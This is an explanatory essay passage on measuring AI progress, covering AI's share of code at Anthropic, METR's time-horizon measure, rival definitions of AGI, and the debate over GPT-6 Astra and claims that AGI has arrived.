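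The 26% deserves more caution than the 90%. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of having AI systems evaluate AI-generated work. Much of the work was rated one level below "leads", so a slightly more lenient rater could raise the figure a good deal. Still, a rise from under 1% in six months is hard to explain by lenient rating alone, if Anthropic rated both months the same way.

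### From code to speed

The share of code that AI writes doesn't convert directly into time saved. Suppose writing code takes 30% of an engineer's time, or 12 hours of a 40-hour week, and the other 28 hours go to deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and meetings. If AI wrote all the code instantly, the same work would take 28 hours, making the engineer about 1.43 times as fast (40/28). If checking the AI's code took an extra four hours, the speedup would fall to 1.25 times (40/32).

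Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law, by which the part of a job that nobody has sped up limits the gain on the whole. In June 2026 Anthropic described human code review in these terms, as the constraint on its own work, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Amodei had said in 2025 that teams were roughly ten times as productive with AI. At that rate a 40-hour week's work would take four hours, so AI would have to do most of the designing and reviewing as well as writing the code.

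The limit holds only while engineers keep doing the same work. When code is easier to produce, they produce more of it, and the filing reports that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. But the extra code may be much less valuable than what they would have written anyway. Anthropic conceded in its June report, when the increase was eightfold, that this figure overstated the real gain. Its employees estimated in a survey that they were four times as productive, and the company thought even that was somewhat high.

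Faster engineers also don't speed up AI research by the same amount, because experiments need computing power as well as people. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that people would have to work about five times as fast to double the overall pace of progress. Anthropic's estimate implied that they would have to work roughly 40 times as fast. Because these estimates are so far apart, even a perfect measure of engineers' speed would leave the pace of research uncertain.

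METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI systems, has tried to measure the gains directly. For *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), it gave every participant the same job, making a program that trains a model run faster, and randomly assigned each person one of two Claude models. People with the newer one, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. The study was a pilot on a single task with an easily measured result. It compared two AI models, so it didn't measure the gain over working without AI.

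Four METR researchers also spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tests about twice as fast as before, and that AI accounted for most of the increase. According to Globaia's summary, they would not have been surprised by a speedup of 1.3 or 3 times, and AI still could not make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders have to trust the researchers' judgement. If they are about right, a 45-fold increase in code accompanied a rough doubling in the rate of progress, though the two comparisons start from different periods.

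### METR's time horizon

METR is better known for another measure, the 50% time horizon, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. METR first times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software. It then has the model try the same tasks, fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. If a model succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks, its horizon is four hours, though it may finish a four-hour task in ten minutes.

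The journalist Timothy Lee (2026) traces the growth of horizons in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. GPT-3.5, which powered the original ChatGPT, could manage tasks of about 30 seconds, GPT-4 tasks of four minutes, and GPT-5, in August 2025, tasks of about three hours. In February 2026, METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a range from 5 to 66 hours. The range was so wide because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR had too few failures to tell where its limit lay.

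The horizon is shorter when the required success rate is higher. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports that METR first measured GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success and 25 minutes for 80%. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from 2026, reached about 16 hours at 50% and 4 hours at 80%. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objected that 50% is a low bar, that nobody has data for 95%, and that unreliability is the main problem with these systems.

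This objection is fair to people who read "16 hours" as a promise, but the 50% is also easy to misread. Redwood Research notes that most of the variation is between tasks. A model tends to succeed repeatedly on some 16-hour tasks and fail repeatedly on others, so 50% is not its chance of success on each one. That rate may be very useful to a company that can tell which tasks the model will succeed on, or can quickly spot a failure and try something else, but even 80% may be too low if mistakes go unnoticed until a product breaks.

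Task length is also an uneven measure of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30. Moving a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than moving it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied the human times and found that the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while their doubling time changed by less than 10%. The trend is thus better established than any single horizon, unless METR timed stronger programmers on its harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not check.

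### Tasks that are easy to check

The horizon depends even more on the kind of task than on the success rate. In spring 2026, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimated horizons for software work that is easy to check and needs no new ideas, such as writing a replacement for an existing program. It put public models' 50% horizon on this work at between a month and several years of human labour, around 20 times longer than on METR's tasks. On tasks picked at random inside AI companies, it estimated a horizon a third to a half as long as on METR's.

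Applying these ratios to the 12 hours METR measured for Opus 4.6 gives about 240 hours (six working weeks) for the easily checked work and 4 to 6 hours for the company tasks. The table adds direct measurements from 2026.

| Tasks | AI systems | Length at about 50% success | Length at higher success |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's set | Claude Mythos Preview | 16 hours | 4 hours (80%) |
| Software work that is easy to check | public models, March | a month to several years | hours or days at most (90%) |
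| Research work at OpenAI | its agents, October | 2–4 hours (46%) | 16 minutes (80%) |
| Research work at Google | its agents | – | 9 minutes (80%) |

The second row is Redwood Research's estimate, based partly on its own trials. In two trials, an AI system worked almost alone on projects that would take people between 3 and 30 years, and seemed to complete 3 to 12 months' worth of useful work. The code was low quality, and the system sometimes stopped early or chose poor priorities. But it could write tests, run them, see what failed and try again, which kept most of its mistakes from doing lasting damage. AI companies can also train models on such tasks more easily, because a computer can mark the results.

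New ideas are harder to get by repetition. One of Redwood Research's trials asked for an improvement to something AI research experts had already optimised, and the system made a few days' to a little over a week's progress. METR saw a similar pattern in a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where anyone can check a result by timing it. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR let each of six models spend up to $10,000 on the problem. The best, Opus 4.8, made training about 1.5% faster, and METR estimated that people need about 16 hours of work for each 1% improvement.

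The last two rows come from Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Naam raised OpenAI's 80% figure to 16 minutes to allow for vague or impossible requests. He estimates that projections from METR's chart are 33 times too long for OpenAI's work and 41 times too long for Google's. Part of this gap arises because METR times skilled programmers who are new to the task, and an expert who already knows the project might be up to ten times faster. The rest probably arises because, in real work, requests are unclear, tasks depend on each other and people disagree about whether the result is good. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, credits METR with listing several of these differences in its original paper.

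OpenAI's agents have also improved on real work. Between March and October, the share of tasks they completed rose from 23% to 46% for two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% for four-to-eight-hour tasks. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but 35% at launching them and 25% at writing the software that serves models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that they still struggle to plan experiments and to judge what research is worth doing.

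METR has begun to test that kind of judgement. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added longer and more open-ended tasks when they updated the time-horizon chart in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that progress on checkable work continued to be exponential. But METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. In the same month, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none of the models met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

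Redwood Research thinks that little of today's AI research is both easy to check and possible without new ideas. Making a research tool run faster meets both conditions, but choosing which expensive experiment to run doesn't. Redwood Research therefore expects models that excel at work meeting both conditions to speed up research only moderately before AI companies run into some other limit. Even so, the month-long horizons were one of the main reasons it raised its estimated chance of a separate milestone, full automation of AI research by the end of 2028, from about 15% to a little under 30%. It also expects that a system vastly better than people at checkable work, but otherwise no better than today's, could speed up research enormously through cheap small-scale experiments. Such a system might bring about what people feared despite being narrow, whereas Deep Blue's narrowness made its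 victory less alarming.

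## Claims in 2025 and 2026 that AGI has arrived

Measures of software work have no threshold above which a system counts as AGI, but people have been announcing its arrival since 2023. That year, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig, co-author of a standard AI textbook, argued in the Noema article *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* that chatbots such as GPT-4 had already achieved generality, the key property of AGI. They expected later systems to be far better, just as today's computers far exceed ENIAC, the 1945 machine now recognised as the first general-purpose electronic computer.

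Other researchers rated much the same chatbots lower. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in the Google DeepMind paper *Levels of AGI*, classed them as "emerging" AGI, the lowest of five grades, because they were too often wrong. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, put GPT-4 at 27% of the way to AGI. GPT-4's abilities were fairly well known by then, so the verdicts differ mainly because each group defined "general" in its own precise way.

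### The essay in *Nature*

The best-known case that AGI is here is a February 2026 essay by four academics at the University of California San Diego: the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin, the linguist Leon Bergen (not the Benjamin Bergen who ran the Turing test experiments) and David Danks, who works on philosophy and data science. According to Mindplex's *Turing's Ghost in the Machine* (2026), its title is *Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear*.

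They start from a common informal definition of general intelligence, "a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophers' news site Daily Nous, quotes their view that no "bright line" separates systems with general intelligence from those without it, and that any exact threshold is arbitrary. We can still recognise clear cases. People have general intelligence, and a pocket calculator lacks it although it calculates better than any person.

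Since no single test can decide whether a system is AGI, Chen and his co-authors propose collecting evidence from its behaviour, as we do with other people. Johnson, writing for the university, describes three tiers of evidence. At the lowest, a system can read, write and hold an adequate conversation. At the expert tier, it wins olympiad gold medals, solves PhD-level problems in several fields and reasons competently about creative and practical matters. At the highest, it makes revolutionary scientific discoveries. Chen and his co-authors judged that the best models had reached the expert tier and noted that few people ever reach the highest.

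A good part of the essay removes requirements. General intelligence doesn't demand perfection, they argue, or mastery of every subject, because no individual person has either. It need not work as a human brain does, and it need not exceed human ability. They then answer more specific objections:

- Models state falsehoods confidently, but people also have false memories and biases.
- Models act only when somebody asks them to, but the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as a source that answers every question correctly, would be intelligent without goals of its own.
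- Models have no bodies, but people would call an alien intelligent if they knew it only by radio, and Stephen Hawking's physical limits did not reduce his intelligence.
- Models need far more examples than a child does, but a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain level plays as well as one who took a single year.

The last answer will not satisfy anyone who, like Chollet, cares about learning. The two masters may be equally good at chess, but the one who needed a year will probably learn the next game faster too.

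In the comments at Daily Nous, Daniel Story raised a different problem with the answer about bodies. The essay defines general intelligence by what humans can do, then calls it a bias towards humans to require abilities that involve a body, although controlling a body takes some thought. An alien speaking to us by radio might be brilliant and still not meet the essay's definition. Another commenter, Will Conner, suggested that general intelligence may require a system to form new goals when its situation changes, and thought the Oracle example barely addressed this. *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that the four slip from talking about general intelligence to talking about AGI. A reader could accept that current models are generally intelligent in some sense and still doubt that they are the AGI people had hoped for or feared.

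The hardest objection is that the same performance is weaker evidence of general intelligence in a machine than in a person. Chen and his co-authors remark that we credit people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than the models have supplied. The philosopher Tim Maudlin replied at Daily Nous that we are right to do so, because we already know that other people produce their answers in roughly the way we do. A shopper can tell at a glance that an apple grew on a tree, but would look much harder after hearing that somebody was selling good imitations. We assume that a person with an olympiad medal can also remember yesterday's conversation, but Deep Blue showed that a machine can have one ability without the others, so we have to check each of a machine's abilities separately.

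Maudlin also argued that a big enough look-up table could give the right reply to everything without any intelligence. This shows that good answers can't prove intelligence. But Chen and his co-authors had claimed only that such answers are evidence of it, and nobody could build the table.

### Whether the term changed

In the sharpest reply to the essay, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus accuse Chen and his co-authors of changing the definition of AGI. Their paper *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, an expanded version of their response in *Nature*, says that the term originally meant robust and flexible competence across a wide range of environments, including unfamiliar ones, and that the essay replaced this with good scores on benchmarks. They cite early work by Shane Legg, Marcus Hutter and Ben Goertzel, so readers can check the claim about the original meaning.

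The oldest known use of the term "AGI" is in a 1997 article on military technology by Mark Gubrud. He described systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and are usable "in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need human intelligence. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, write that Legg, later a founder of DeepMind, independently came up with the term in 2001 for a book Goertzel was preparing. The book, published in 2007, described AGI as having "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control", and as able to solve many kinds of complex problems and learn to solve problems it did not know about when it was built.

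Chen and his co-authors ask for less than this. They drop self-control when they say the Oracle needs no goals, and they ask little about learning after a system's makers have finished with it. The charge that they redefined AGI is fair on both counts.

It is much weaker on other points. Morris and colleagues report that Legg and Goertzel also described AGI more simply, as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. The *Nature* essay starts from nearly the same words.

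Legg and Hutter's 2007 work doesn't help either side much. They defined intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formula for it adds up an agent's performance over every environment a computer could simulate, giving simpler environments more weight. Nobody can calculate the total exactly, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026), which uses it to define progress in AI, calls the score hypothetical. A chess program would score low and a person higher, but the formula doesn't set a score at which AGI begins. It also counts only what an agent achieves, not how. This fits badly with the rest of the reply, which argues that behaviour is not enough.

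Gary Marcus, one of the three, had made a broader charge in *The Five Stages of AGI Grief*. In 2023 he defined AGI as flexible, general intelligence at least as resourceful and reliable as a person's, and both Goertzel and Legg approved. He complained of "mission creep" since then, citing the economic definition in OpenAI's Charter as an example. But the Charter dates from 2018, five years before his definition, and Gubrud's definition already referred to industrial work.

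A simpler objection uses the essay's own starting point. In *Do we already have AGI?*, written in early 2026, Todd listed cognitive tasks at which the models of the time were worse than almost everyone. They could not manage a job that took more than a couple of days, such as organising a contractor to decorate a bathroom. They often got lost on simple websites, fell for scams when running a vending machine, learned little from experience beyond about a week's work, and played Pokémon worse than children. If that list was right, they could not do "almost all" of what a human can do, despite the medals they had won. Todd also compared them with four prominent definitions of AGI, including those from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, and Hendrycks and colleagues, and found that they met none.

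Quattrociocchi and colleagues go further and argue that two systems can behave alike while working quite differently. In the 1960s psychologists trained pigeons to pick out photographs with people in them, even ones the birds had never seen, but nobody concluded that pigeons reason as we do. In a study where language models and people rated news sources, they often reached the same verdicts, but where the evidence was thin, people held back and the models answered confidently. This is a weakness in the models, but the researchers found it by looking at behaviour in harder cases, so it supports improving behavioural tests more than abandoning them.

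The reply also cites an estimate that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. That estimate predates the models of 2026, and it depends on how quickly firms adopt AI as well as on what AI can do.

### Six grades of breadth and performance

Morris and colleagues leave out many of the same requirements as the *Nature* essay. After comparing nine earlier definitions, they concluded that a machine can be AGI without thinking as people do, being conscious or having a body. It also doesn't have to be in use, because they judge it by what it could do. Unlike the essay, they require the ability to learn new skills and a set level of performance.

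They rate systems separately for breadth and for performance. The lowest grade, level 0, is for things that involve no AI, such as calculators. The table shows the other five levels, with the examples they gave.

| Grade | Performance compared with people | Narrow systems | General systems in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Terry Winograd's language program of 1971 | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
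| 2. Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | none |
| 3. Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | none |
| 4. Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none |
| 5. Superhuman | better than everyone | AlphaZero | none |

The word "skilled" makes these grades much harder to reach than they look. If one adult in ten can program, a model that programs better than 90% of all adults may only be better than the people who can't program. To be graded competent, it has to match the median programmer, which means beating 95% of all adults.

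A general system gets a grade if it performs at that level on most cognitive tasks, even if it does much better on some. Morris and colleagues thought "competent" AGI was closest to what most people had meant by the term, while the definition in OpenAI's Charter was closer to "exceptional". According to Todd, a 2025 update of the paper still rated the best models as "emerging".

The grades let people describe progress without arguing over a single threshold, but assigning them still takes judgement. The paper doesn't list the cognitive tasks, and it says that nobody can classify systems unambiguously without a standard set of tests. The name of the lowest grade, "emerging AGI", may also confuse people, since somebody could quote it as evidence that ChatGPT was AGI in 2023.

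### Ten abilities at 10% each

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, did write a list, with more than thirty co-authors including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Marcus himself. They define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. To make this exact, they used the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by giving people many different tests and finding which scores tend to rise and fall together. The theory counts each group of related scores as one broad ability.

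The paper names ten abilities and gives each 10% of the total score. An evaluator scores a system on the tasks under each ability, and a system that gets full marks counts as AGI.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing new long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
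| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total (%) | 27 | 57 |

One published assessment gives a clear example of jagged abilities: GPT-5 received full marks for mathematics and none for remembering what someone had told it a day earlier.

The total score is less reliable than the profile of scores across abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the abilities equally to reward breadth, but they say that other weights could be reasonable. GPT-5 would have scored 66% if knowledge, reading and mathematics counted double, and 52% if storing memories counted double. They also chose the weights within each ability, giving planning 1% of the total, the same as moving a mouse pointer quickly, and calculus 2%.

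The weights don't change which systems qualify, because a system needs every mark to reach 100%. They affect only how close a system seems to be. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with a score of 90% and no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend publishing the whole profile of scores.

It is also doubtful that a well-educated adult would score 100%. The sample questions ask for the shape of a sulfur tetrafluoride molecule and the role of the Guardian Council in Iran, and many good historians can't do calculus. The paper acknowledges that a full score would require someone "highly proficient" in everything it covers, which is more than a college degree guarantees. Burnell and colleagues criticize existing efforts of this kind for lacking solid comparisons with people, and propose giving the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample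 of adults who have at least finished secondary school.

### Where a human list draws the line

The main criticism of the ten abilities is that they come from a theory of how people differ, which may not pick out the right abilities to test in machines. The theory identifies an ability when some people score higher on it than others, so it can easily miss something that practically every adult does equally well, and a machine may lack exactly that. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both got full marks for common sense, on questions such as whether making a sandwich takes longer than baking bread. Yet most of the 53 models that Opper AI tested in 2026 advised walking to the car wash to get a car washed.

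Even researchers who start from human psychology disagree about which abilities belong on the list. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) sets out a version of the theory with 16 broad abilities, including smell, touch and bodily movement. Hendrycks and colleagues left these out because they wanted to measure the mind rather than its sensors and limbs. The 16-ability version also treats storing and retrieving long-term memories as one ability. Hendrycks and colleagues split it in two, as newer versions of the theory do, which doubled the weight of GPT-5's weakest area. If they had counted it as one of nine equally weighted abilities, GPT-5 would have scored about 61%.

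Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind also list ten items, but different ones, including attention, social cognition and metacognition, which is a system's knowledge of its own thinking. They don't list mathematics as its own item, and they measure speed separately because it depends partly on hardware. They think some aspects of human thought probably don't matter for machines, and that machines will probably have abilities people lack. Aguilera Briones adds that nobody knows whether an adapted test measures the same quality in a machine as in a person, and that testing more people can't answer this.

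The two lists lead to opposite judgments of a model that keeps notes. Language models don't normally learn from their conversations, so developers let them save notes to read later, or give them a very long record of what has happened. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions". They argue that a long record takes a lot of computation, fails on work lasting days or weeks, and hides the model's inability to learn from experience. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including any built-in tools. They admit that this is a little like saying a person becomes more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

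OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, takes the second view. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he said that whether a system's memory sits inside the model or in a scratchpad is a detail, as long as the system can learn from people and adapt to them. He was surprised how far the models had come by writing things down.

He is probably right for an employer who wants an assistant that remembers instructions, and trials can settle Hendrycks and colleagues' practical complaint. On ARC-AGI-3, a model did almost perfectly when it kept its earlier reasoning and much worse when it had only its own notes, but those games are far shorter than a job.

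### "I do think we're there"

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* quotes Brockman telling reporters, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he left users to decide whether the model met their definition, and Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* reports that he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". He had been less definite in the Stratechery interview, recorded before the launch, where he said OpenAI was in the AGI era but that the model to cross most people's threshold might be the previous one, Astra or the next.

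OpenAI has more than one threshold for AGI. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) set Brockman's remark beside the definition "generally smarter than humans", which the company was using in 2023. OpenAI's Charter requires a system to outperform people at most paid work, and a system could be smarter than people in most conversations without doing that.

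Three days later Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". He mentioned the 100,000 Nvidia chips that had trained Astra (Roytburg, 2026, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*). He also promised 400,000 more, on the same day that OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution (The Next Web, 2026, *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming*). Huang had already declared AGI earlier that year, based on the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw (TechSpot, 2026). Because he sells the chips and gave different grounds each time, his declarations are poor evidence about Astra.

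Marcus answered within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, from the consultancy Forrester, agreed that Huang had defined nothing, but accused Marcus of moving the goalposts too. It said Marcus had helped write *A Definition of AGI* but was now relying on ten tasks from a bet, several of which look more like tests of superintelligence.

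Marcus made the bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage at the end of 2024, before the paper, so he did not invent a harder test in response to Astra. A stronger complaint is that his tasks are too hard. Even his shorter list of 2022 included writing a 10,000-line program without bugs, which few people could do.

### Astra against the proposed tests

On 10 September the AGI Society, which is linked to an academic journal and conference on the subject, published *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). The Society observed that neither Brockman nor Huang had named a definition, a test or a standard of evidence, and that researchers have no generally accepted test for AGI. So it assessed Astra against tests proposed since 1950.

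Astra did best on problems with definite answers. It reached the human standard on ARC-AGI-3 when it could keep its reasoning between moves, and it scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. It also did something close to another item on Marcus's 2022 list, which was to turn a proof written in ordinary mathematical language into a form that a computer can check. According to OpenAI, an unreleased model produced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and Astra then translated the proof into formal language and verified it.

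Such a discovery would belong in the highest tier of evidence by the *Nature* essay's standards. But AGI Society points out that the proposed proof came from the unreleased model, and that finding abilities across several systems does not show that Astra has them all.

Its results on practical work were more modest. Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer programs, 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests AI agents at the command line, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. It is hard to judge from these scores whether Astra is AGI, because the tests have no pass mark for AGI and a score of 41% means little without knowing what a person would get. Other evidence shows that Astra did not meet the Charter's definition. In October OpenAI's own agents failed at more than half of the research tasks that take its staff two to four hours, and in November Astra's successor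 fell short of the standard that Epoch AI sets for its employees. Astra also could not pass the test of making coffee in a stranger's kitchen, because it has no body.

The computer scientist Toby Walsh told the Australian Computer Society that ARC-AGI-3 measures one specific part of AGI and that the "general" in the name probably means "there will never be a single test".

Some of the best-known tests had not been run on Astra. The AGI Society could cite only results from earlier GPT models for Turing's imitation game and for the Lovelace Test, which asks whether a machine can create something its designers can't account for. Those results are probably good enough for conversation, since GPT-4.5 had already fooled most judges, but they are a poorer guide to abilities that change quickly from one model to the next.

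Nobody can officially grade Astra on the Google DeepMind scale without the standard tests that Morris and colleagues asked for. *A Definition of AGI* scores models only up to GPT-5, which got zero for storing memories. Astra's score there would depend largely on whether the examiner let it read its own notes.

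## When changing the test is justified

People argued about chess programs and chatbots in much the same terms as they now argue about Astra. The accusation of moving the goalposts came up in all eight cases, which makes them seem more alike than they are.

| Test | Original concern | How it was met or dropped | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation game (1950) | machines that think and understand | judges took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of five-minute games | judges seldom probed for understanding |
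| Championship chess (1950s) | machines that can reason about anything | Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 | every ability except chess |
| Winograd schemas (2011) | everyday common sense | RoBERTa reached 90% in 2019 | knowledge that a model could use in other tasks |
| ARC-AGI (2019–2026) | learning unfamiliar tasks | models solved nearly all of each version, the third by November 2026 | open-ended goals, changing rules, physical tasks |
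| AGI clause (2019) | one investor controlling AI that does most paid work | OpenAI and Microsoft dropped it in April 2026 | an agreed way to tell when it applied |
| Metaculus question on "weakly general" AI (2020) | when general AI will arrive | still open, with three of four conditions roughly met | a last condition that people care about |
| AI's share of code (2025) | AI taking over engineering and AI research | over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026 | research judgement, and a matching gain in speed |
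| Announcements of AGI (2023–2026) | AI that can do whatever people can | several people declared it, without an agreed test | long jobs, and learning from experience |

Deep Blue's method was the narrowest, but a broad system can also pass a test by narrow means. GPT-4.5 could write essays and code, yet much of its success in the Turing test came from the persona it was told to adopt. RoBERTa's result is harder to classify, because patterns in the wording explain only part of its score.

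ARC-AGI tracked an ability that people cared about. Practice on similar puzzles probably inflated some of the earlier scores, but GPT-6 Astra, which came close to 100% on the games, also solves very hard mathematics problems, so it isn't limited to one task as Deep Blue was. The software measures also tracked real progress, since OpenAI's agents got better at the company's own research tasks while METR's time horizons grew. The mistake with those measures was to treat the share of the code that AI wrote as the share of the work it did.

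Nobody has changed the wording of the Metaculus question to suit an argument, and that is part of the problem, because its Atari game has become steadily less relevant. The conversation game, however, changed long before any machine passed it. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) describes how ELIZA's creator called his own program a "striking form of Turing's test" in 1966, and how practical contests came to dominate people's idea of the test from the early 1990s. Critics who say that small talk falls short of Turing's oral exam on sonnets are therefore returning to an older standard, although Turing's forecast about five minutes of questioning did encourage the contests.

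### Reasons to suspect the critics

Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* accuses people of moving the goalposts. A friend told the writer that if people in 1995 could see today's AI, most would call its intelligence humanlike, or even superhuman. The article also cites Hofstadter's view that once a machine has an ability, people dismiss that ability as mechanical to keep humanity special.

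The 1995 audience would probably say what the friend expects. But they would be judging by conversation and assuming, as nearly everyone did then, that a machine able to talk like this could also organise an office move or remember last week's meeting. Their opinion after employing it for a month would be more informative.

Psychologists have tested whether people change their standards when they hear of progress in AI. Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin, then both at Stanford, had noticed that people discussing AlphaGo's victories soon turned to what AI still couldn't do. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) reports that they listed ten attributes that people share with AI, such as using logic and language, and ten that seem distinctive to people, such as holding beliefs, being moral and having relationships. A survey of 200 people confirmed the division.

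Of about 800 other people, half then read an article about advances in AI and half read one about trees. They all rated how essential each attribute is to being human, and those who read about AI gave the distinctive attributes higher ratings. Follow-up experiments found the same when people merely heard that AI was improving. In all, Santoro and Monin ran four experiments with nearly 5,000 people in the months before ChatGPT appeared.

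Santoro and Monin named their finding the AI effect, but it differs from the effect McCorduck described, in which people stop counting an ability as intelligent once a machine has it. They had expected something similar but didn't find it. People who had read about AI rated logic and language just as essential as people who had read about trees did. The only qualities they rated as more essential were those machines seemed to lack. Participants were also judging what is essential to being human, which is different from being intelligent. Someone can decide that love matters more to being human than they had thought and still accept a conversation game as a fair test of thinking.

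An experiment from Munich looks worse for the critics. In *The Eternal Robot*, Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach (2020) asked 481 people to imagine replacing a robot's parts with human ones in 20 steps, including the parts responsible for emotions, memory and logical thinking, or replacing a human's parts with robotic ones. On average, people still rated the robot 18% robotic when all its parts were human, but rated the human only 4% human when all its parts were robotic.

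In a sample of mostly students, about a third of those who judged the converted robot explained why it wasn't fully human. The most common reason was that it had not come about naturally, and one person wrote, "It is a machine and it remains a machine". It is reasonable to think that being human depends partly on where you came from, and these people might still have agreed that the finished creature could think. But for anyone who thinks about intelligence in the same way, no test result could ever count as evidence of it.

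The accusation of moving the goalposts is strongest against critics who never say what would satisfy them. Karl Popper, the philosopher of science, held that intellectual honesty means stating the conditions under which you would give up your position, as Imre Lakatos (1970) explains in *Science as Successful Prediction*. Monin describes a common response to each advance, that it isn't real intelligence but only mimicry and pattern matching. A person who says this about every system, without describing something that would not be pattern matching, has not stated those conditions. McDermott's argument about Deep Blue also applies here, since any intelligence looks mechanical once someone explains how it works.

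Several of the best-known doubters have done better by committing themselves to conditions before they knew the result, though some of the conditions have faults. Kapor signed a bet with detailed rules, Marcus published a list of tasks, and Chollet has a rule for deciding when AGI has arrived.

### Bottlenecks that were not the last

A series of new demands can look like bad faith when it isn't. Suppose a buyer asks whether a used car has passed an inspection. It has, but the seller's brother did it, so the buyer asks for an independent one. The seller produces one from four years ago, and the buyer asks for something recent. The seller may feel that nothing will ever be good enough, but the buyer has asked for the same reason each time, to find out whether the car is safe.

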